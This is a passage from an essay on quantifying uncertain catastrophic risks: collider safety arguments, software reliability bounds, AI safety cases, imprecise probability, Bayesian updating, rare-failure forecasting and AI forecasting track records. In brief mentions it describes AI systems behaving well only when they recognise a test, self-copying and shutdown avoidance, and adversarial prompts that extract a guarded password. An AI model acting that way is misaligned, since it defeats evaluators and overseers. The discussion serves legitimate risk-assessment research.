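Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the safety argument and got a tighter upper bound on the chance of disaster, less than one in a trillion per year. The original argument had an important flaw, but its conclusion seems to have been right. Flawed arguments for true conclusions are common, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may be very small.

Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, rather than estimating that risk themselves. If a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of at most 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report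 should not be the final word.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black-hole analysis, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The article compares this with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the assessment is wrong, and treats that chance as the ceiling on the risk. The risk could be far below that ceiling. If the assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in a million, the risk is 1 in 100 million, which is still 32 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has run safely since then, but this does little to settle how small the risk was, because the collider would almost certainly have run safely even with a risk of one in a million.

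Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole analysis for giving three arguments in sequence. The first is that black holes should evaporate. The second is that if they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. The third is that if they are both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion.

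But the arguments may share a theory or a mistake. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, shows that when nobody knows how dependent two safeguards are, the chance that both fail is at most the smaller of their separate failure chances. The same limit applies to arguments. Without evidence that their flaws are independent, the chance that three arguments are all flawed could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

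Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that when nobody knows of any mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in 10 million.

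### A conservative bound from software reliability

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem when an expert says, "I'm 95% confident that this system fails at most once in 10,000 demands." The statement leaves out how bad the system might be in the other 5% of cases. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the worst average failure probability that such a statement allows. Let y be the claimed limit and x the expert's doubt. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true and 100% if it is false, so the average is

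(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 95% confident that a probability is at most 1 in 10,000, the average probability could be as high as 5.01%, about 500 times the claimed limit. To guarantee an average of at most 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident in the limit.

In the argument-failure formula, the bound corresponds to assuming that failure is certain if the argument is flawed. If the expert could also be sure that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands even if the claim is false, the worst-case average would drop from 5.01% to 0.0145%. It is therefore often more useful to ask how bad the system could be if the claim is false than to ask for a little more confidence in the claim.

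Bishop and colleagues found the bound too pessimistic to be practical on its own, but successful tests quickly make it less so. After one success, the system can't be one that always fails, so the worst case is less severe. The table starts from 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.05%. In the last column, the expert also gives a 50% chance that the software has no faults.

| Demands met without a failure | Worst average | Worst average, with a 50% chance of no faults |
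|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 5.02% |
| 1 | 1.33% | 1.31% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.042% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.019% |

In the middle column, no number of successes can bring the average below 0.05%, because the worst case puts all of the expert's 95% at that limit. This lower limit disappears if the expert gives some probability to the software being perfect.

The British nuclear power station Sizewell B is a practical example of such reasoning. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software of its main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The assessors went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a separate, simpler protection system. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

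The bound applies to a single demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many demands, because the beliefs that are most pessimistic about one demand need not be the most pessimistic about a thousand. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

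### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Several industries rely on safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is one of several works that apply them to the most advanced AI systems. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence such a case deserves. They examined part of an argument that an AI system cannot give cyberattackers much help.

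That part had just seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component. If confidence in each were 95%, multiplying would give 70% for the conclusion. Adding the seven 5% doubts gives 35%, so confidence in the conclusion would be at least 65% however the components depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues suspected that developers would find 99.3% very hard to reach, especially where a component depends on judgements about the future. They also pointed out that several different arguments for a claim might justify more confidence in it.

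Even 95% confidence would leave a lot of risk unexamined. If a developer is 95% confident that a deployment has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the software reliability bound on the chance of disaster is again about 5%. Barrett and colleagues note that developers can choose between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more.

Test results also support weaker conclusions than they seem to. In a hypothetical example from *R-BED*, an AI system causes harm in 12 of 40 trials without a safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. The harm rate seems to have fallen by a factor of 24, but if we use a low estimate of the rate without the safeguard and a high estimate of the rate with it, the results support only a reduction to 41% of the original. Even with no harm in any trial, it would take 2,995 trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in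 1,000.

That number assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would break the second assumption, and more tests of that kind would not help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that AI companies' published safety plans fall short of what mature fields expect, even though the systems in those fields can't actively subvert their own assessment. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, likewise cautioned against expecting high confidence from its 2024 sketches of safety cases.

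### Weights without evidence

The obvious objection to a catch-all component is that no evidence supports its weight, so a forecaster can produce almost any forecast she likes by choosing that weight and the probability she attaches to the outcome if her explicit models are all wrong. Suppose those models make a catastrophe 0.1% likely, and she thinks it would be 30% likely if they are all wrong. If the weight on the catch-all could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, it would contribute between 0.03% and 3% to her forecast. If the 30% could also be as low as 1%, the contribution could be as low as 0.001%.

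Retraction rates help a little with setting the weight, but past papers are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is if a particular argument about it fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea of this probability. In the collider case they avoided choosing a value by working backwards from an acceptable risk, which is a good approach whenever the decision has a clear threshold.

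For many models of AI, as for catch-alls, expert opinion, reference classes and past performance give little guidance on the weights. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024) that some of the uncertainty about AI can't meaningfully be quantified. Nobody can list all the ways people might use a general-purpose system, let alone all the people those uses might harm. Before a system is released, someone can foresee that criminals will trick it into writing malicious software but have no basis for giving that a probability.

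### Ranges, boxes and possibilities

One response is to report every probability that the evidence allows. In the example, the weight of 0.1% to 10% gives a total between 0.13% and 3.1%. In this approach, called imprecise probability, the result is the two ends of the range, with no judgement about which values between them are more likely.

A probability box does the same for an unknown quantity. It has two cumulative curves, and the true curve lies between them. Suppose the engineers know that the river's yearly peak has a standard deviation of 1 metre, but know only that its mean is between 2 and 4 metres. The chance of the peak passing the 7-metre wall is then between about 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 740.

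The ends of a range like this are assumptions too, so it may not assume less than a mixture does. The engineers' earlier forecast of 0.23% is above the top of the range because it included a small chance that the centre was above 5 metres, which the range rules out.

Possibility theory doesn't require the values given to different outcomes to sum to 1. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (Lawson, 2024) applies it to forecasts of ozone pollution. Each outcome gets a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, which serves as an upper limit on its probability. An outcome's necessity, meaning how certain it is, equals 1 minus the possibility that it doesn't happen. If steady AI progress has a possibility of 1 and a sudden acceleration has a possibility of 0.4, the necessity of acceleration is 0 and the necessity of no acceleration is 0.6.

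The possibility that at least one of several things happens equals the highest of their separate possibilities. Splitting one model into two variants therefore doesn't give it extra influence, whereas it would if a forecaster weighted all models equally. But ten separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a possibility of 0.1, have a combined possibility of only 0.1, so the method is better for issuing warnings than for adding up risks. Lawson recommends it mainly for cautious users working at the limit of what anyone can predict, and thinks it needs plainer language before forecasters use it with the public.

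### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a related method to policymakers. P(doom) is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks P(doom) mixes up several questions.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because you know that one of the six sides has a star. Its Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, which is 4/6 because you know that two sides are blank. If you assume that the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as those you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

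A mixture can represent the same die. The hidden sides have 0, 1, 2 or 3 stars, which makes the chance of a star 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Belief and Plausibility are the two ends of this range, and the mixture needs weights for the values in between. If each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, the chance of a star is 5/12, or 42%, instead of 1/3. The example therefore shows that a single figure can rest on an unstated assumption about the hidden sides, not that probability can't handle ignorance.

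For AI risk, Lohn suggests splitting an expert's view into three shares that sum to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (Belief), certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two shares alone, so an expert who gives 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is Belief plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. In one study, a worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI 250 times higher than a sceptical group did. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it, but this is only a mathematical possibility because nobody asked them.

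Lohn's conversion is a choice. Splitting the 99.6% evenly between the two outcomes would turn the second expert's 25% into 50%. An analyst who combines experts' views faces an even bigger problem. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The table shows Lohn's results for different interpretations of the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the rest of each view means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
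|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule discards contradictions between the experts and scales up the remainder, while Yager's counts them as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at stating Belief than probability. He mainly wants clearer communication. He advises continuing to ask for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. This advice seems useful even to someone who never uses the rest of the theory.

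### Too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to derive the figure from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

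They also object to catch-alls. We can't use a model to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so any forecast that allows for that possibility is partly a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because exaggerating tail risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes on the order of 100 million questions before a common scoring rule reliably favours the better one. A recalculation gives roughly 100,000 if both answer the same questions, and roughly 1,000 if all the true probabilities are also below 1%. A long tournament about rare events could therefore expose this habit,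 though it would still be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill on AI extinction.

Their political argument, which doesn't depend on scoring, is that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and a guess isn't good enough. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

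A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That principle is about legitimate government and doesn't make the risk small, so someone can accept it and still think the risk is serious.

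### Acting on a range

Some decisions don't need a single probability. If the catastrophe with a probability between 0.13% and 3.1% would cost $1 billion, a safeguard that rules it out is worth buying at $1 million but not at $40 million, whichever probability in that range is right. RAND's advice to prefer policies that do tolerably well across many futures works best in cases like these.

At $20 million, the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability is above 2%, which is inside the range. Someone who refuses to state a weight still has to buy the safeguard or go without it. If she wants the lowest expected cost, buying it implies a weight of at least 6.4% on the catch-all, and going without it implies a weight of at most 6.4%. This is the main argument for stating weights openly, because people can then criticise them.

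A defender of ranges can answer that she has no such weight and is following a rule that doesn't need one. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Robust Forecasting*, study two such rules and show that for a yes-or-no outcome both depend only on the lowest and highest probabilities. One rule minimises the worst expected loss. Without the safeguard that loss is $30.9 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so she buys it. The other minimises the worst regret, where regret is how much more she can expect to lose than if she had known the right probability. Her worst regret is $18.7 million if she buys the safeguard and $10.9 million if she doesn't, so she doesn't buy it.

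The two rules disagree in this decision. Minimising the worst loss gives the same answer as using the single probability at the top of the range, where the catch-all has a weight of 10%. Minimising the worst regret gives the same answer as using the probability in the middle, 1.6%, where the weight is about 5%. The answer can also depend on where the range ends. If the highest plausible weight were 20% instead of 10%, the middle would be 3.1% and both rules would favour the safeguard. There is no more evidence for an upper limit of 10% than for one of 20%.

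## Checking a mixture and updating it

It is worth checking that a forecast follows from its own assumptions before arguing about how to act on it. The simulation may have drawn too few samples, the result may depend mostly on one weight that nobody has examined, or newer evidence may have made the weights out of date. Simulation error from too few samples is the easiest of these problems to find and fix.

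### Simulation error

In a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 draws, a 1-in-10,000 event occurs once on average. There is a 37% chance that it never occurs, which would lead the forecaster to report a probability of zero. If it occurs three or more times, which has an 8% chance, she would report at least triple the true probability. The standard error as a fraction of the probability is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of occurrences, so an error of 10% requires 100 expected occurrences, or about a million draws. If the event never occurs in N draws, she can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N, which is 0.03% for 10,000 draws.

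She can often avoid most of those draws by simulating each component separately and combining the results by weight. In the engineers' four accounts of the river, the failing dam had a weight of 1% and a 50% chance of causing a flood. If they simulate all four accounts together with 10,000 draws, the dam causes about 50 floods, so the estimate of its contribution has an error of 14%. If they simulate the dam account separately, 1,000 draws reduce the error to 3%.

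Importance sampling saves even more. The forecaster draws from a different distribution, chosen to make the event common, and then corrects for having done so. With f for the real density and q for the one she draws from,

P(E) ≈ (1/N) × sum of f(x)/q(x) over the draws in which E happens.

With the river's centre fixed at 3 metres, the yearly peak has a 1 in 32,000 chance of passing the 7-metre wall, so estimating that chance with a 10% error takes about 3.2 million draws in an ordinary simulation. The engineers could instead draw peaks from a curve centred on 7 metres, so that half the draws are floods. A peak of 7 metres is 2,981 times as likely under the shifted curve as under the real one, so it counts as 1/2,981 of a flood, and a peak of 7.5 metres counts as 1/22,026. With these weights, about 450 draws are enough for the same 10% error.

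Importance sampling can fail badly if the event can happen in a way that the shifted distribution rarely produces. The estimate then looks precise but leaves out part of the risk. Another problem arises when the draws are inputs to a real AI system rather than to a model of a river. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that importance sampling works by causing many failures during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

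### Which component supplies the answer

Once the arithmetic is reliable, the forecaster can remove each component in turn, rescale the other weights to sum to 1, and see how the forecast changes. She can also double each weight in turn and shrink the others in proportion. The table shows the results for the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year, using the three allowances for fixed computing power and a fourth possibility, that research strictly needs more computing power. The third allowance gave a chance "below 1%", taken here as 0.5%.

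| Component | Weight | Chance of ten years in one | Adds (points) | Forecast without it | Forecast with its weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Davidson and Houlden's cuts | 26.7% | 18% | 4.8 | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| A cut to one-third instead of both | 26.7% | 11% | 2.9 | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| A cut to one-third instead of the first only | 26.7% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Research strictly needs more computing power | 20% | 0% | 0 | 9.8% | 5.9% |

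The forecast is 7.9%, and it stays between 4% and 12% under all of these changes. The flood forecast is much more sensitive. Removing the dam component cuts it from 0.60% to 0.10%, and doubling that component's weight raises it to 1.10%.

Forecasters can also use the "adds" column to check a mixture. A component's share of the total is the weight it should have if the outcome happens and the forecaster learns nothing else. The dam accounts for 83% of the flood probability, so if the town floods next year, the engineers should be 83% sure that the dam failed. They can ask now whether they would believe that. If they would sooner blame the broken gauge, something is wrong with their weights or with the probabilities inside the components.

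### Updating the weights

The same calculation, Bayes' rule, is behind Bayesian model averaging and applies to any evidence.

Take a machine that fails either once in a million trials, with a weight of 95%, or once in 1,000, with a weight of 5%. Its initial risk per trial is about 5 in 100,000. A thousand trials then pass without a failure. That was 99.9% likely at the low rate and 36.8% likely at the high rate, so the weight on the high rate becomes

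0.05 × 0.368 ÷ (0.05 × 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.999) = 1.9%.

After a thousand clean trials, the risk is about 2 in 100,000, and the high rate still accounts for 95% of it. Someone who concluded from those trials that the risk was one in a million would be too low by a factor of 20. The two rates contribute equally only after about 4,000 clean trials, and after 10,000 the high rate contributes almost nothing.

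A failure moves the weights much more than a success does. If the machine fails on trial 1,001, the weight on the high rate rises from 1.9% to 95%.

Years without an event change the weights in the same way. For the yearly risk that is either 0 or 2%, with equal weight, 50 years without an event have a probability of 36.4% if the risk is 2%. The weight on 2% therefore falls from 50% to 26.7%, and the current yearly risk falls from 1% to about 0.5%. After a century without an event, it is 0.23%. Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding an event requires these falling risks, which give the 43% chance of an event in a century found earlier. A constant 1% risk would give 63%.

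All this assumes that the past trials resemble the future ones. If the machine's makers have since replaced half its parts, the old record deserves less weight, and AI developers have the same problem with every new model. One can roughly adjust for this by counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the thousand clean trials count as only 100, the weight on the high rate falls from 5% to 4.5% instead of to 1.9%.

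People can also disagree about what the evidence means. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), to read and argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't why their forecasts changed.

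The groups also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

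Some of this stubbornness follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor if they agree on how likely an observation is with and without a coming catastrophe. The odds corresponding to probabilities of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 200, and they still will after any number of such observations. An observation ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming would move 20% to 71% and 0.12% to 1.2%, which widens the gap in percentage points. One a tenth as likely would move them to 2.4% and 0.012%. So people who share the evidence, and even its interpretation, can stay far apart for a long time. It helps if each forecaster writes down beforehand how likely a result is under each component, because it is easy to decide afterwards that one's favourite model predicted it.

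### A rare mode that the sample misses

Clean trials provide little evidence about a failure that needs an unusual input if none of them contained such an input. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that, for one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a forbidden request. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

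They studied a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025, which doesn't need any actual failures. It scores each evaluation prompt by how close the model comes to failing, for instance by the probability that its reply is harmful. With S(τ) for the share of prompts that score above τ, the method assumes that, for the highest scores,

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

The evaluator fits this line to the top few scores and extends it to estimate the worst score in a much larger deployment.

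Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of this forecast into parts. Random noise usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true tail is curved, the straight line can make it too high or too low. If the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks, the error also includes what they call an occupancy term, which always lowers the forecast. Fitting a better curve can't remove this term. When scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict scores on the rare ones.

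To study the problem, they built two settings in which the evaluation set (the "fit set") has about an 87% chance of containing none of the rare, dangerous inputs. In the password game, a small language model has instructions never to reveal a password, and each prompt tries to extract it. The rare prompts end in text that an algorithm optimised to break this model. In the gridworld, a simulated agent has to reach a goal, and the rare layouts are full of traps.

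| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rare inputs | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| Inputs in the fit set | 44 | 96 |
| Inputs in the deployment set | 891 | 1,920 |
| Cut in squared error from correcting the forecast only | less than 6 times | 6 times |
| Cut from training the model to be safer or perform better | less than 6 times | 15 times |
| Cut from training the model to be predictable | about 60 times | 14 times |

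The last row is the paper's own proposal, which changes the model so that its worst scores lie closer to the line, since the forecaster can't see the rare inputs. This predictability training repeatedly splits a large collection of inputs into a small fit set and a large deployment set, forecasts one from the other, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It blocks adjustments that would make the forecast accurate by making the model riskier. In the password game, the highest chance of a leak on new passwords fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as under ordinary safety training. In the gridworld, predictability training did no better than ordinary training until the forecasts were also corrected, which brought the reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold.

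Schwarzer and Niekum designed these two artificial settings to make the original forecast fail, but it also failed on real prompts. They took toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. A version of their training meant to change the model as little as possible brought that error within 0.3 orders of magnitude and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

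However, the training collection has to contain the rare inputs, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on new examples of the kinds used in training, so the remedy can't be relied on for an attack that nobody has thought of. It should still help a developer who knows about a kind of attack but can't include it in every evaluation.

For that, the forecaster needs a component for the hidden mode, with a weight that falls only as fast as the sample justifies. Someone who gave a 50% chance that the rare type exists in the password game should still give it 46% after seeing 44 prompts, all of the common types. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one input of a type with share s of all inputs, she needs about 3/s random inputs. That is 940 for the password game and 300 million for the one-in-a-hundred-million prompt.

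Even a huge sample won't help if its prompts are of a different kind from those in deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the fit sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment sets from the other families, the squared error of the original forecast rose by a factor of four and a half.

### What scores can show

A single yes-or-no outcome tests only a mixture's average probability. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two bell-like distributions over a probability, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2). Both have a mean of 60%, and although the second is much wider, they get exactly the same score as each other whether or not the event happens. The two engineers who put the plant's accident risk at 1.009% will likewise get identical scores next year. Only outcomes that depend on the same unknown, such as accidents at several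 plants of the same design, could tell them apart.

Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by training a small language model to produce a spread as well as an average, using disagreement among human forecasters on Metaculus and price movements on the betting market Polymarket. The spread predicted the size of forecasting errors better than AI models' own statements of confidence did. This method is useful for ordinary questions, but it relies on human disagreement to indicate ignorance, and people can all overlook the same thing.

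Testing even a mixture's average takes many forecasts when the events are rare. Machete (2012) explains in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* that calibration (the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) is a property of a series of forecasts, so nobody can judge it from one. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% probability, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens. With 300 events the chance is 5%.

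The choice of scoring rule also matters here. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Forecast | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if the event happens |
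|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.980 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.01% has an expected Brier penalty only 1% higher than one who always says 1%, but an expected logarithmic penalty 65% higher. The expected gap between their total scores reaches two standard deviations after about 640 independent questions under the logarithmic score and about 1,600 under the Brier score.

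The logarithmic score therefore seems the better choice for rare events, but one surprise can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, so a disputed resolution can decide who wins. Machete examines mixing the model's forecast with the long-run distribution of past outcomes, a remedy for faulty models that also limits the penalty for a surprise. If outcomes of a certain kind have a past frequency of 2% and the long-run distribution gets a weight of 5%, the mixture always gives that kind a probability of at least 0.1%, and the penalty can't exceed 6.9. The past record provides no such minimum for an outcome that has never happened.

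Large collections of scored forecasts exist. ForecastBench compares AI models with human superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. That accuracy is averaged over many questions, so it doesn't show that either group can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

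### The record on AI benchmarks

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. The 2022 tournament that produced such different estimates of extinction risk also asked participants to forecast AI's results on several tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems later achieved results that the participants had thought unlikely.

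| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results in the table all depend largely on how fast AI as a whole improved. Multiplying the four rows under Bayes' rule would treat them as independent and give the experts' views 65 times as much support as the superforecasters'. If the results amount to a single piece of evidence, the factor is between 2 and 4.

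More recent surveys mostly show the same pattern. In late 2025, experts on a regular panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, with a median of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the result is weaker evidence of unexpectedly fast progress than it seems.

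The evidence from time horizons is stronger. The survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which began on 20 April, asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median implied a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than METR's longest estimate for the 50% horizon, 196 days. These forecasters could have done better by continuing the trend. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence) describes one person's forecast of the 50% horizon, made in mid-January, that was also clearly too conservative by early March.

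Forecasters don't always underestimate, however. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
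| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This group did well on most of the tests and overestimated one, but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Outside AI, participants in the 2022 tournament sometimes overestimated progress. They expected much cheaper green hydrogen, and far more carbon dioxide captured from the air, than the world achieved by 2024. So forecasters don't always underestimate technology, and the bias in AI forecasts may depend a good deal on who is asked.

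A forecaster can use such a record to set the width of her ranges. For the four percentage scores in the table, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.65 in log-odds. If her median for a similar test a year ahead is 50%, that error suggests an 80% range from about 30% to 70%. Four results from one year give only a rough figure, and she should use wider ranges for longer horizons. She should also look at the whole panel, not just its median. The median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, so a mixture of everyone's forecasts would have given the surprising result a higher probability.

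Good scores on such questions don't show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far from the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, beat most individuals. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules score very well until a rare event occurs.

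The record does matter for the chance of very fast progress. On a normal curve, an outcome at least three standard deviations above the forecaster's centre has a probability of 0.13%. Moving the centre half a standard deviation closer to that threshold raises the probability to 0.6%, and making the curve one and a half times as wide instead raises it to 2.3%. Widening the curve on both sides would also make very slow progress more likely, which the AI results give little support for. She could instead widen only the upper side, or add a component in which progress is faster than her current range allows.

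## Reporting one number from a spread of probabilities

After building and checking a mixture, a forecaster usually has to report a single figure, which can depend heavily on how she averages. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the essay that the Analytica model followed, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from AI outside human control at 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean of the same simulation is 9.65%.

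Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund's estimate was 15%, assuming that someone builds AGI, and it had said that a figure as low as 3% would be a major change. The choice of average therefore determined whether the result fell above or below 3%. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

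### One survey, six answers

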